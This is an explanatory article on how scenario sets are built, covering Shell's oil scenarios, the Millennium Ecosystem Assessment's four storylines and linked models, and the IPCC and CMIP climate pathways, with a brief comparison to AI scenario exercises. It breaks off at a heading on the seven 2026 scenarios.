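# How environmental assessments build scenario sets, and whether AI risk scenarios are built as well

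## What is a scenario set, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario set is a small group of contrasting accounts of the future that one body publishes for use together. Each account describes how the coming years or decades could plausibly go, and its writers do not claim that events will follow it. Military planners began using scenarios in the early Cold War, and oil companies followed in the 1970s. Environmental scientists have since built some of the largest sets. Two of the best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a worldwide study of ecosystems and human well-being published in 2005. Governments, institutes and forecasting groups now also publish scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

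A forecast is easier to prove wrong than a scenario. Pierre Wack, who directed much of the planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, gives an example in *Scenarios* (1985), his account of that work. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that US national output would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. Events can't prove a scenario wrong in this way, because nobody claims that it will happen. This suits people who must plan for decades they cannot foresee, but it also means that a poor scenario can go unnoticed for years. Readers therefore have to judge a scenario set largely by how its makers built it.

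### Prediction, projection and scenario

*Methodology for Developing the MA Scenarios* (Alcamo, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes predictions, projections and scenarios. A prediction, also called a forecast, is an attempt to describe how a variable or system will most likely develop. A projection depends on assumptions that may not hold, such as assumptions about economic growth or new technology. Scenario writers may start from projections, but they often add other information and may tell the result as a story.

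"The world will eat twice as much meat in 2050" (an invented example) is a prediction. "If Asian incomes grow by 5% a year, the world will eat twice as much meat in 2050" is a projection, and it can be sound even if Asian incomes stall. A scenario would also explain why incomes grew, where the new pasture came from, what governments did about the lost forest and whether people's tastes changed in response.

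The ecosystem assessment borrowed its formal definition of scenarios from the IPCC. In 2000, the IPCC defined them as "plausible descriptions of how the future may develop", based on coherent and internally consistent assumptions about the main driving forces and relationships. The glossary in the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I* keeps almost the same wording and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

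In this definition, "plausible" is weaker than "probable". A plausible future has more than a negligible chance of happening, but it may be less likely than the alternatives. "Consistent" means that, as far as current knowledge goes, no part of the account contradicts another. Alcamo and colleagues warn against applying this too strictly, since an apparent contradiction sometimes turns out to be a real and surprising connection. Their example is a scenario of climate change in which parts of the lower atmosphere cool.

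Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) wrote *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* in response to calls to clear up confusion over what "scenario" means. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) use a scheme that sorts scenarios by the question they address: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. A scenario of what will happen is a forecast in narrative form, and would not count as a scenario under the ecosystem assessment's definition.

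Environmental assessments use scenarios instead of forecasts because, according to Alcamo and colleagues, experience with global environmental studies has shown that prediction is difficult or impossible over long periods, particularly beyond 10 to 20 years. *Global Scenarios in Historical Perspective* (Raskin, Monks and colleagues, 2005) gives three reasons: scientists do not fully know the present state of the world or the rules by which it changes, complex systems can shift abruptly even when the rules are known, and people have not yet made many of the choices that will shape the outcome. More data will not remove the uncertainty about those choices, and publishing a scenario can add to it because readers may change course in response.

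### The working vocabulary

A *driver* is a factor that shapes the outcome, such as population or the yearly improvement in crop yields. A *critical uncertainty* is a driver that is very influential and very hard to predict. For Shell in France around 1970, the future supply of natural gas was a critical uncertainty because gas was the only fuel that could compete with oil.

The *storyline* is the written narrative of a scenario. The IPCC's A2 storyline, published in 2000, describes a fragmented world in which regions prize self-reliance, population grows fast and poor countries' incomes catch up slowly. *Quantification* turns the story into numbers that a computer model can use, and lets the writers check the story against the results. For a storyline with "high" mortality in the ecosystem assessment, for example, the modellers chose a trend in the top fifth of a range of demographic projections.

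Scenarios also differ in direction. *Exploratory* scenarios start from the present and follow the drivers forward, as when the ecosystem assessment traced what would happen if countries put regional safety ahead of cross-border problems. *Target-seeking* scenarios start from a goal and work back to possible routes to it. IPBES is an intergovernmental body that does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Its *Methodological assessment report on scenarios and models of biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2016) describes three routes to a 2050 in which biodiversity loss has stopped, hunger has ended and warming stays below 2°C. One relies on global technology, another on decentralised solutions and the third on changes in consumption. The report also describes *policy-screening* scenarios, which compare options already under consideration. In a Thai watershed, for example,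 researchers and residents compared how much sediment would reach the rivers if rubber plantations expanded and if forest was conserved. Global assessments have mostly used exploratory scenarios, while national and local bodies have made more use of the other types.

### From Herman Kahn to the oil embargo

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn popularised the method, which grew out of Cold War planning and war games. In 1967, he and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. Wack and his Shell colleague Ted Newland joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute that same year, according to Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a critical history of the Shell scenarios. The exercise produced two versions of the world up to 2000, one with free trade and steady growth and one with protectionism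 and government control.

Shell planned six years ahead, using a computerised system built on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Longer-term studies suggested that the oil market would soon turn in favour of sellers, so in 1971 the company tried scenarios. Wack's team first wrote four: a future without surprises, one in which the producing countries tripled their tax take, one of low economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and were internally consistent, but top managers could not use them. Wack thought this was because the team had presented raw uncertainties without giving managers a basis for judging them.

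The planners then studied the main actors one by one. The oil companies' logic implied that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but its government had good reason to pump less, because it could not usefully spend that much money and oil in the ground would hold its value better than bank deposits. Wack called such a finding a "predetermined element", something whose cause is already in place but whose effects are still to come. He compared it to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which towns downstream can expect a flood within days.

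In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption began in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation, and the scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with the disruption. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners wrote this family, which included a scenario they nicknamed "three miracles", largely to show managers how much would have to go right for supply to be sufficient.

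The embargo came in October 1973, after war broke out in the Middle East. Shell (2013), the company's own anniversary history, says its decision makers were by then "mentally prepared for the worst". But Wack, who had every reason to praise the work, wrote that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentation, and that six scenarios had been far too many. Andersson considers the whole story mythologised. She also shows that Shell took its early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the producers' cartel, so the scenarios were partly meant to persuade.

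Shell's exercise did involve prediction, although Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that Shell-style planning was never really about predicting the future. In 1972 Wack's team thought the A family of scenarios was the most likely outcome, and by 1973 it regarded a disruption as certain, with only the date, the size and people's reactions in doubt. The scenarios therefore contained a forecast, which was right about the direction but wrong about the date and the trigger.

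### Crossing two uncertainties

Many consultants now teach a simpler method than the one Shell used in 1972. A facilitator brings together a small group of experts, who list the drivers that bear on a question and pick the two they consider most important and most uncertain. They choose two contrasting outcomes for each driver and draw the two drivers as the axes of a grid. They then give each of the four quadrants a name and a story.

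Wack describes an early grid from Shell's French company that combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would keep favouring its national oil companies or open the market. Raskin and colleagues read the IPCC scenarios of 2000 as a similar grid, in which A means a weak commitment to sustainable development and B a strong one, while 1 means a world that integrates and 2 a world that fragments.

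*The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a survey of techniques, credits Wack with the grid and says it has unfortunately become the default, since most practitioners do not know that more than two dozen other techniques exist. Wack wrote that the French version, which combined obvious uncertainties, had led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies, though studying how the uncertainties interacted later proved useful.

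If each driver has two possible outcomes, *n* drivers give 2ⁿ combinations, so two drivers give four and five give 32. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), which automates scenario building with planning software, models possible wars among six countries. Six countries form 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. That is far more than a workshop can write stories for. The grid reduces the number to four only because the participants settle every other driver by judgement, quadrant by quadrant. The scenarios therefore depend heavily on the choice of axes, which a group may make in an afternoon.

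### Why publish several futures

One reason to build a scenario set is to test a plan. Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with a milder B scenario as a check. The next year the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. A set for this purpose has to relate closely to a particular decision, and a few scenarios are enough.

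Researchers instead need common inputs. If one team studies crop failure and another sea-level rise, nobody can combine their results unless both assumed the same emissions. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) of 2000 served this purpose, and two later sets serve it together. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) give four trajectories for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) give five storylines of world development to combine with them. Such a set must be fully quantified, cover a wide range, and stay unchanged long enough for hundreds of teams to use it, but it does not have to surprise anyone.

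A scenario set meant to unsettle expectations needs to surprise its readers. Wack came to think that his real product was a change in how managers saw the world. For that purpose he also considered a surprise-free scenario essential, even though such futures rarely come to pass, because managers who cannot find their own outlook anywhere in the set are likely to reject all of it. Computing researchers use scenarios for a range of purposes. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 papers, 21 of them mainly about AI, and found that scenarios were used to anticipate threats, provoke ethical reflection and let marginalised groups imagine technology on their own terms, among other things.

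A set that serves one of these aims well can serve another badly. The mandate for SRES ruled out policies to cut greenhouse gases, so the scenarios suited researchers who wanted to know what would happen without such policies, but they could not help a minister compare carbon taxes. Several modelling groups later published variants with climate policy added.

Anchoring and groupthink can narrow a scenario set, whatever its purpose. *Anchoring* is the influence of a first number, a first draft or a present trend on later judgements. Scenario planning is supposed to counter it, but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that it does so as mixed. *Groupthink* occurs when the members of a group converge on one view because they defer to each other or share the same sources, so ten experts who have all read the same three reports may add little to what one would have written alone.

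### The exercises compared

The main environmental scenario sets extend fifty years or more into the future, while the AI exercises cover only a few years. The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios of AI in 2030 as part of its work on frontier AI. *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a single detailed storyline that branches into two endings. Its writers present it as their best guess, so it is closer to a forecast than the other scenario exercises are.

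| Exercise | Body | Year | Scenarios | Time horizon | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRES | IPCC | 2000 | 4 storylines, each with several model runs | 2100 | Supply climate research with a wide range of emissions |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | 2005 | 4 | 2050, some results to 2100 | Explore links between ecosystem change and human well-being |
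| RCPs | Climate research community | 2011 | 4 | 2100, with simple extensions to 2300 | Give climate models common emissions and concentrations |
| SSPs | Climate research community | 2017 | 5 | 2100 | Provide social and economic backgrounds to combine with the RCPs |
| AI 2030 scenarios | UK Government Office for Science | 2023 | 5 | 2030 | Help policymakers prepare for several courses of AI development |
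| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | 2025 | 1 storyline with 2 endings | Mainly to the end of 2027 | Set out the writers' best guess in concrete detail |

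## How did the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment build its four scenarios?

The UN Secretary-General commissioned the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment in 2000. Its researchers combined a global study with local and regional ones, of which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) counts 34. They studied ecosystem services, the benefits people draw from nature, such as food, fresh water, soil formation, climate regulation and the cultural value of a landscape. A Scenarios Working Group, chaired by the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and the economist Prabhu Pingali, wrote four global scenarios of how those services might change by 2050.

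Alcamo and colleagues describe the procedure as 14 steps in three phases, but the team often went back to revise earlier steps.

| Phase | Steps |
|---|---|
| Organisation | 1. Set up a guidance team. 2. Set up an expert panel. 3. Interview future users. 4. Settle the objectives. 5. Write the focal questions. |
| Storylines and quantification | 6. Draft "zero-order" storylines. 7. Organise the models and begin quantifying. 8. Revise the storylines. 9. Quantify them. 10. Revise the storylines in light of the numbers. 11. Revise the model inputs and run the models again. |
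| Synthesis and review | 12. Send out drafts for review. 13. Work in the comments. 14. Publish. |

### From interviews to focal questions

The guidance team was made up of the working group's chairs and secretariat, and the larger panel was mainly scientists. Before drafting any storylines, the guidance team interviewed about 70 leaders and decision-makers from around the world about their hopes and fears for the future. The assessment had also surveyed its intended users at the outset about what they expected from it, and the team used the results. Those users were national governments, companies, civil society organisations, and the UN conventions on biodiversity, wetlands and desertification.

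The team used the answers and the panel's discussions to write one main question: what would plausible changes in the world's development do to ecosystems and their services over the next 50 years, and what would that mean for human well-being? The team then split it into four questions, each about a strategy that decision-makers were already debating. The strategies were to put economic and human development first, to concentrate on the safety of one's own region, to rely on environmental technology, and to manage ecosystems locally and learn along the way. The interviews and survey therefore affected how the scenarios differed from each other, as well as which topics they covered. This set contrasted policies, whereas one built for climate modellers might have contrasted high and low emissions.

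The scientists also had to sort out their own disagreements. Nakićenović, McGlade and colleagues recall in *Lessons Learned for Scenario Analysis* that the working group needed several meetings to understand how far scientists from different disciplines differed in their core beliefs about how the world works. These differences often concerned the same issues that policymakers wanted the scenarios to address.

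### Four strategies carried to 2050

The team next assembled what it called building blocks: drivers and their uncertainties, dilemmas that ecosystem managers would soon face, points where history could branch, and decision-makers' beliefs about nature. Two critical uncertainties came to dominate the discussions. One was how connected the world's institutions would be. The other was whether people would manage ecosystems proactively, to head off damage, or reactively, believing they could repair it later. The second uncertainty stems from a disagreement about whether ecosystems are fragile or robust.

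| Scenario | Institutions | Ecosystem management | Strategy it tests | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Orchestration | Connected | Reactive | Fair trade, economic growth and global public goods such as health and education | Ecological problems grow too large to repair |
| Order from Strength | Fragmented | Reactive | National security and protected regional markets | Poverty, conflict and ecological breakdown |
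| Adapting Mosaic | Fragmented | Proactive | Local management, with learning by experiment | Neglect of global problems such as climate change and ocean fisheries |
| TechnoGarden | Connected | Proactive | Green technology and markets in ecosystem services | Failure of heavily engineered ecosystems |

The four scenarios fit the two-axis grid that consultants teach, but each one also addresses one of the focal questions, so the design did not have to rely on the axes alone.

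In *Four Scenarios*, Cork, Peterson and colleagues tell each story from the viewpoint of someone looking back from 2050. In Global Orchestration, successful cooperation around 2010 persuades governments that global rules and money can fix most problems, and the United Nations gives up peacekeeping to concentrate on social and economic equity. In Order from Strength, wealthy countries guard their borders and set aside nature in parks, while people in poor countries exploit whatever they can to survive. Adapting Mosaic begins with the failure of global institutions. Trade barriers rise at first, but information moves almost freely, and communities copy what works elsewhere. They eventually find they cannot protect a local fishery from a warming ocean, and begin to rebuild wider networks. In TechnoGarden, governments assign property rights to ecosystem services, so polluters pay for the harm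 they cause and landowners earn money by protecting a watershed.

The writers deliberately gave every scenario both attractive and unattractive features. Nakićenović and colleagues argue that a future with only good or only bad developments would probably be neither plausible nor consistent. Even in Order from Strength, the bleakest of the four, some aspects of life improve in countries that are already rich. The group agreed that such a world could not last, but its members were surprised by how much they disagreed about how and when it would break down.

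A few writers turned the group's ideas into prose, and Cork and colleagues admit that each member would have written each scenario differently. The team checked the drafts by writing timelines and milestones for each one. It then presented the storylines to the assessment's board, members of the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, people who had built other scenario sets, and several groups of decision-makers.

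### Turning words into numbers

A storyline can simply say "rapid technological progress", but a model needs a figure for each region and period. Over several workshops, the modellers translated the storylines into assumptions about population, economic growth, technology, human behaviour and institutions. They defined "low" mortality as the bottom fifth of the demographic projections and "high" as the top fifth. For farming, they ranked the scenarios and gave the one with the most intensive agriculture the fastest growth in crop yields and the largest expansion of irrigation. They represented some institutions directly, for example as import tariffs, and others indirectly, through an assumption about how strongly education responds to rising incomes.

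Alcamo and colleagues accept that several sets of numbers would fit each storyline, so another team could have chosen different ones. For mortality, a cut-off at 10% instead of 20% would have fit the word "high" just as well and produced a more extreme scenario.

The group chose five existing models, looking for global coverage, publication in peer-reviewed journals, relevance to ecosystem services and enough flexibility to fit the storylines. IMPACT, from the International Food Policy Research Institute in the United States, calculates food production, trade and prices. IMAGE, a Dutch model, covers climate and land use. WaterGAP, from the University of Kassel in Germany, compares water use with water supply. AIM, a Japanese model, tracks many kinds of environmental change, with an emphasis on Asia. Ecopath with Ecosim, from the University of British Columbia, simulates how fishing changes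 marine life. No global model of marine ecosystems existed, so the group made an exception for this one and ran it for several separate seas.

No single model could follow a change in diet all the way to a water shortage, so the modellers *soft-linked* some of them. They ran one model, saved its output and fed this into the next, instead of running everything at once as a single program. Suppose that in one scenario Asian incomes rise and people there eat more meat. The models would deal with this as follows:

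1. IMPACT represents the world food market as 43 countries and regions trading 32 crop and livestock products. More demand for meat means more demand for feed. The model finds the prices at which world supply and demand balance each year, and from these it calculates how much each region grows, eats and trades.
2. The modellers add up these results to match the 17 regions and 12 crop and animal types in IMAGE. IMAGE calculates how much cropland and pasture this production requires and places it on a global grid of half-degree cells, each about 55 km across at the equator. New farmland goes first to cells with good potential yields that lie close to existing farms and to water.
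3. Energy use and land clearance release greenhouse gases, and from these IMAGE calculates changes in temperature and rainfall. In the final runs it also passed results back to IMPACT, showing how climate change and the use of poorer land would affect yields.
4. WaterGAP takes the irrigated area from IMPACT, and the climate, livestock and electricity figures from IMAGE. It works out how much water irrigation needs, adds the needs of households and industry, and compares the total with the water available in each place. The result is a map of water stress.

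The AIM team used the same population, income and technology assumptions but exchanged no results with the other models.

The researchers used a cruder method for biodiversity because no global model could translate the scenarios into numbers of species. For plants, they relied partly on the species–area relationship, an old rule in ecology usually written as S = cAᶻ, where S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, and c and z are constants estimated from field data. If z is 0.25 (an illustrative value), a region that loses half its habitat keeps 0.5^0.25, or about 84%, of its species. The formula estimates how many species will eventually be lost, but not when.

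The linked system calculated more than 20 indicators, but the modellers ran some models well beyond their usual range. IMPACT normally ran from 1997 to 2025, and its developers extended it to 2100. They could not formally test its uncertainty because its equations have no known statistical properties. The modellers also did not recalibrate the models to each other's output, though most of the models had started from comparable international data. Alcamo and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the detailed maps as broad patterns, not as predictions for particular places.

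### What the scenarios showed for 2050

By 2050, Global Orchestration emits almost five times as much greenhouse gas as TechnoGarden, but warming ranges only from 1.6 to 2°C across the four scenarios. Nakićenović and colleagues attribute this narrow range to the use of a single integrated assessment model and a single climate model. They contrast it with the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8°C, which drew on several of each. Relying on one model does hide uncertainty, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the IPCC's range is for the end of the century, when differences in emissions will have had another fifty years to build up.

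The scenarios that are better for people are not always better for nature. Global Orchestration brings the largest gains in human well-being, especially in developing countries, but also the fastest loss of forest. TechnoGarden puts the least pressure on ecosystems and improves four of the assessment's five components of well-being (material welfare, health, security, social relations, and freedom and choice). In Adapting Mosaic, well-being improves considerably in the global South and changes little in the North. Well-being falls in Order from Strength, which has the fastest population growth, the lowest incomes, and the heaviest water use.

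In all four scenarios, demand for ecosystem services rises and ecosystems come under more pressure. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's *Scenarios Assessment* (2005) concludes that in three of the four, large changes in policies and institutions can reduce some but not all of the harm, and that those changes were not under way.

However, agreement between the scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same linked models produced the main numbers for all four and population grows in every one. Nakićenović and colleagues also acknowledge a tacit assumption that nature's capacity to provide services has biophysical limits. Agreement between the scenarios doesn't support that assumption, since all four share it.

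### One round between stories and models

The writers and modellers were supposed to revise their work in turn until the storylines matched the model results, but they had time for only one round. The modellers ran the models with the first set of inputs, the writers adjusted the storylines, and the modellers made small changes and ran the models again. Nakićenović and colleagues estimate that a high level of consistency would have required two or three full rounds.

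The gap between model and story is widest in Adapting Mosaic. The models project falling crop yields, less food and high prices, while in the story people learn to cooperate and overcome many of these problems. Cork and colleagues suggest reading the two together, as a hopeful and a less hopeful version of the same future, and they mark the main differences in footnotes. Even so, the models did not confirm the story for one of the four scenarios. There may also be a contradiction between scenarios, as Nakićenović and colleagues concede. Global Orchestration grows richest without spreading new technology vigorously, while TechnoGarden spreads new technology without growing fast.

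The models also had a weakness that more rounds would not have fixed. The assessment presented feedbacks between nature and society as its main advance on earlier scenarios, but only the storylines included them. In the models, economic growth could damage an ecosystem, but the damage could not slow growth. This biases the results most in favor of Global Orchestration, which has the fastest growth and some of the heaviest damage. The models also could not represent abrupt change, such as a fishery collapsing once catches pass a threshold, or quantify cultural services.

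Nakićenović and colleagues also call the conversion between words and numbers ad hoc. They propose fuzzy sets, a mathematical way of handling vague terms, as one remedy. Modellers would state the degree to which each value counts as "high" instead of drawing a line at 20%. For example, a certain death rate might be 0.3 high and a worse one 0.9. Modellers would still have to make a judgement, but other researchers could see and change it.

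The set also lacks a best case. The team considered combining the strengths of Global Orchestration, Adapting Mosaic and TechnoGarden in a single sustainable future, but decided against it because the right mixture would differ from country to country. A minister could therefore learn the risks of each strategy from the scenarios, but not what a successful combination would require.

### More involvement at the local level

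Leaders helped choose the questions at the start but had much less say in the answers. Representatives of business, the public sector and the international conventions received periodic reports on the global scenarios and gave feedback. Alcamo and colleagues explain that global decision-makers are a diffuse group, whereas a local team can often name the people who will decide. Nakićenović and colleagues recommend bringing more policymakers into the working group.

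The local assessments involved people more closely. *Sub-global Scenarios* (Lebel, Thongbai and colleagues, 2005) describes workshops in Chile and Costa Rica that were also used to find out what residents valued. Researchers in southern Africa used community theatre to reach people with little formal education, and a team in Wisconsin made cartoon animations about the future of a lake district. The southern African team also worked at three levels, with five local studies inside two river-basin studies, which were inside one regional study.

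Local teams also asked different questions. More than half of their scenario exercises treated governance as a key uncertainty. Others centred on issues that a global panel would be unlikely to choose, such as mining in the Chilean desert or HIV/AIDS in Papua New Guinea. The local scenarios were less quantitative than the global ones. Only three exercises quantified their storylines, because the rest lacked time, models or expertise. The local work did little more than the global scenarios to address ecology, and only one exercise, in the Mae Chaem area of northern Thailand, explicitly addressed uncertainty about how ecosystems would react.

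Policymakers at different scales could judge the same scenario differently. In one local scenario in Portugal, farmers abandon their fields and move to the cities, which local policymakers considered a bad outcome. The same events are consistent with Global Orchestration, which policymakers at higher levels considered the best of the four scenarios for human well-being. Findings like this came too late to influence the global storylines. Some members of local teams also served on the global team, but most of the exchange consisted of local examples that the writers added after the global scenarios were complete.

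### What IPBES changed

IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, took up these problems in its 2016 assessment of scenario methods, which matched each type of scenario to a stage of policymaking. Exploratory scenarios like the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's help put a problem on the agenda. Target-seeking and policy-screening scenarios help governments design a response. Target-seeking scenarios also include a successful future, which the earlier set had left out.

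In the same month, Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A creative look at ecological futures* (2016) presented six researchers' proposal for a new generation of scenarios. Several of them had worked on the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. Carpenter had co-chaired the working group, Garry Peterson had helped to lead the writing of the storylines, and Kasper Kok and John Agard had worked on the local assessments. They urged IPBES to build scenarios with local participants and at several scales at once, so that local differences would shape the global scenarios. Peterson added that IPBES should endorse the process but let it run fairly independently, because a body that answers to governments finds it harder to handle politically contested issues.

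IPBES experts then developed the Nature Futures Framework, which starts from three reasons people value nature: for its own sake, for what it provides to people, and as part of a culture or way of life. The framework places these reasons at the corners of a triangle, and participants describe a future they would want somewhere inside it. For a dammed river, people near the first corner might remove the dam, people near the second might run it for clean water and flood control, and people near the third might restore a traditional fishery. All three futures are meant to be good. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment started with a strategy and explored what would follow from it, whereas this framework starts with the future people want and then explores how they could get there.

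IPBES's member governments welcomed the foundations of the framework in 2022. Researchers have since applied it at scales from a national park in the Dutch coastal dunes to the whole of Europe, for which they produced land-use scenarios to 2050. The framework is a tool for making scenarios and supplies no storylines or model inputs, so two teams that use it may produce results that can't be combined. Lebel and colleagues found the same problem in the local studies of 2005, whose outcomes were too varied to compare readily.

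## How do climate scientists build a shared set of scenarios?

One team wrote the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's storylines and linked its models. In climate research, many groups pass results down a chain, so they all have to start from the same few scenarios. Energy and land-use modellers estimate future emissions. Climate modellers feed these into *Earth system models*, large simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. Other researchers then use the resulting temperatures and rainfall to study harvests, floods and disease.

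The list of scenarios has to be short because each run of an Earth system model takes a lot of computing time. Every six or seven years, modelling groups around the world run the agreed scenarios as part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme organises. The IPCC relies heavily on the results. Researchers have redesigned the list three times since 2000, each time to fix problems with the previous one.

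### Stories first, then concentrations

The IPCC produced the SRES scenarios of 2000 itself. Like the ecosystem assessment a few years later, it began by writing storylines, of which there were four. A1 described fast growth and converging incomes, A2 a fragmented world of self-reliant regions, B1 a converging world that turned to services and clean technology, and B2 a world of local solutions and moderate growth. Six modelling teams then turned these storylines into 40 sets of emissions. Because several models had quantified each storyline, the writers picked one run per storyline as the *marker scenario*, which would represent the others in later research.

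Working in this order took years because climate modellers could not start until the emissions were final, and impact researchers then had to wait for the climate modellers. The IPCC's 2007 report still relied on the scenarios of 2000 (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). Those scenarios also left out climate policy, as their mandate required.

For the next set, the research community took over from the IPCC and reversed the order of work, starting from *radiative forcing*. This is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system compared with pre-industrial times, measured in watts per square metre. Researchers picked four levels for 2100 (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5). For each level, they took a published run from a different *integrated assessment model*, a computer model that links the economy, energy, land use and emissions. These four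 runs became the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Climate modellers could start using them straight away while other researchers wrote new storylines. The lowest level was out of reach without strong climate policy, so the set now included futures where climate policy succeeds as well as futures where it fails.

However, the RCPs did not give impact researchers a fixed set of assumptions about society. The same flood does more harm in a poor, crowded delta than in a rich one with good defences, and a forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre is compatible with either.

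### Five societies on two axes

The SSPs filled this gap. The axes of their scenario grid are two outcomes: how hard a society would find it to cut its emissions (challenges to mitigation) and to live with a changed climate (challenges to adaptation). The axes of a scenario grid are usually causes, such as whether the world's institutions are connected or fragmented. Researchers worked backwards from the two outcomes to the kinds of population, schooling, institutions and technology that would make each task easy or hard.

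| Pathway | Challenges to mitigation | Challenges to adaptation | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Low | Low | Clean technology, good schooling, falling inequality |
| SSP2, Middle of the road | Medium | Medium | Present social and economic trends broadly continue |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | High | High | Nationalism, slow growth, fast population growth in poor countries |
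| SSP4, Inequality | Low | High | A rich minority can develop clean energy, but the poor majority cannot protect itself |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development | High | Low | Rapid growth on coal, oil and gas, which also pays for protection |

The storylines contain no climate policy, so that researchers can add it separately. In effect, researchers draw a matrix with the five SSPs as columns and forcing levels as rows. The cell "SSP2-4.5" describes a middle-of-the-road society whose governments do enough to keep forcing to 4.5 watts per square metre. Some cells stayed empty because only SSP5 reached 8.5 watts without climate policy and no model could bring SSP3 down to 2.6.

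An impact researcher can combine the climate from one cell with the population from another column to study how the same warming would affect a richer or poorer society. This works only if the climate depends on total forcing and hardly at all on how the world reached that level. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) report that the limited research so far supports this assumption, but call for more research on air pollution and land use, which vary by region and could affect local climates.

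### From a storyline to a marker run

An SSP storyline becomes numbers in two stages. First, specialists produce tables for every country. If the storyline describes poor schooling and weak health care, demographers choose birth, death and migration rates to match, and calculate the population by age, sex and education. Economists use these figures, along with assumptions about productivity, to calculate national income. In the second stage, all the modelling teams work from these tables.

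In the second stage, each team translates the rest of the storyline into settings for its own integrated assessment model. "Slow progress in clean technology" may become a high future price for batteries, and "resource-intensive lifestyles" may become more car travel and more meat. The model then calculates which fuels and crops would meet the demand, and the resulting emissions. To reach a lower level of warming, the modellers usually put a price on emissions and raise it until the model run meets the target.

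A simple identity shows why very different stories can lead to similar emissions:

CO₂ emissions = population × income per person × CO₂ per dollar of income

Very different societies can produce similar emissions. An invented world of 12 billion people who each earn $25,000 a year and emit 0.2 kg of CO₂ per dollar would emit 60 billion tonnes a year. So would a world of 8 billion people who each earn $75,000 and emit 0.1 kg per dollar. The first world resembles SSP3 and the second SSP5. When modelling teams tried both SSPs for the highest-emissions scenario in the 2026 set, they got reasonably similar emissions, with SSP5 often slightly higher.

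Models also produce different results from the same storyline, because they represent technology, trade and farming differently. For the original SSPs, six teams ran the storylines, and the researchers chose one run to represent each SSP, called its marker, each from a different model. This gave climate modellers a single set of emissions for each scenario they ran, and the other runs showed how much the result depended on the choice of model.

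### The making of the 2026 set

The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) designs the newest scenarios, which are for CMIP's seventh phase, CMIP7. In its previous round, about five years passed between the first emissions data in 2015 and the last climate runs in 2020, so the scenarios' opening years had already passed by the time impact researchers could use them. Critics had also disputed whether the highest and lowest scenarios were plausible.

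The labels were also a problem. At a workshop in Bangkok in April 2023, participants found that names like "SSP2-4.5" could confuse people who only wanted to know about the climate outcome (IPCC, 2023). Two months later, 78 people, 41 of them online, attended a meeting in Reading, England, to outline the new set. Most came from climate modelling projects related to scenarios. *Pathways to next generation scenarios for CMIP7* (van Vuuren, Tebaldi and O'Neill, 2023) reports that participants objected to the old labels because they made a level of forcing seem tied to one particular society. They strongly preferred plain words such as "high" and "medium".

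The participants split into groups on science, policy and services to other users. The policy group wanted a scenario of current policies and a worst case. The services group asked for scenarios that ran beyond 2100 and for early social and economic data. By the last day, the participants broadly agreed on a middle scenario that continued current policies, a high one below the old maximum, and several low ones relevant to the Paris Agreement. Under that agreement, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C.

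The steering committee presented its first ideas in two webinars in September 2023. Late that year it sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people around the world, and in May 2024 it asked scientists and other users to comment on a revised draft. Seven modelling teams started work in September 2024, before the journal received the design paper. The paper went through another public review and came out in April 2026. By then the teams had delivered their data to registered researchers, and the first climate runs took place that spring. The emissions data became public on 1 September 2026.

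The organisers admitted that the Reading timetable was very aggressive. It had the modelling teams finishing around the start of 2025 and climate runs beginning in the middle of that year, but the teams delivered about a year late. Researchers who study impacts lose the most time because they are at the end of the chain, and Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that the schedule for the next IPCC report leaves these researchers little time.

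The delay is less of a problem than last time because the new scenarios start from more recent data. The teams matched the scenarios' emissions to estimates for 2023, kept them close to current trends until 2025, and let them diverge from 2026 onward. The previous set used historical data only up to 2015.

### The seven scenarios

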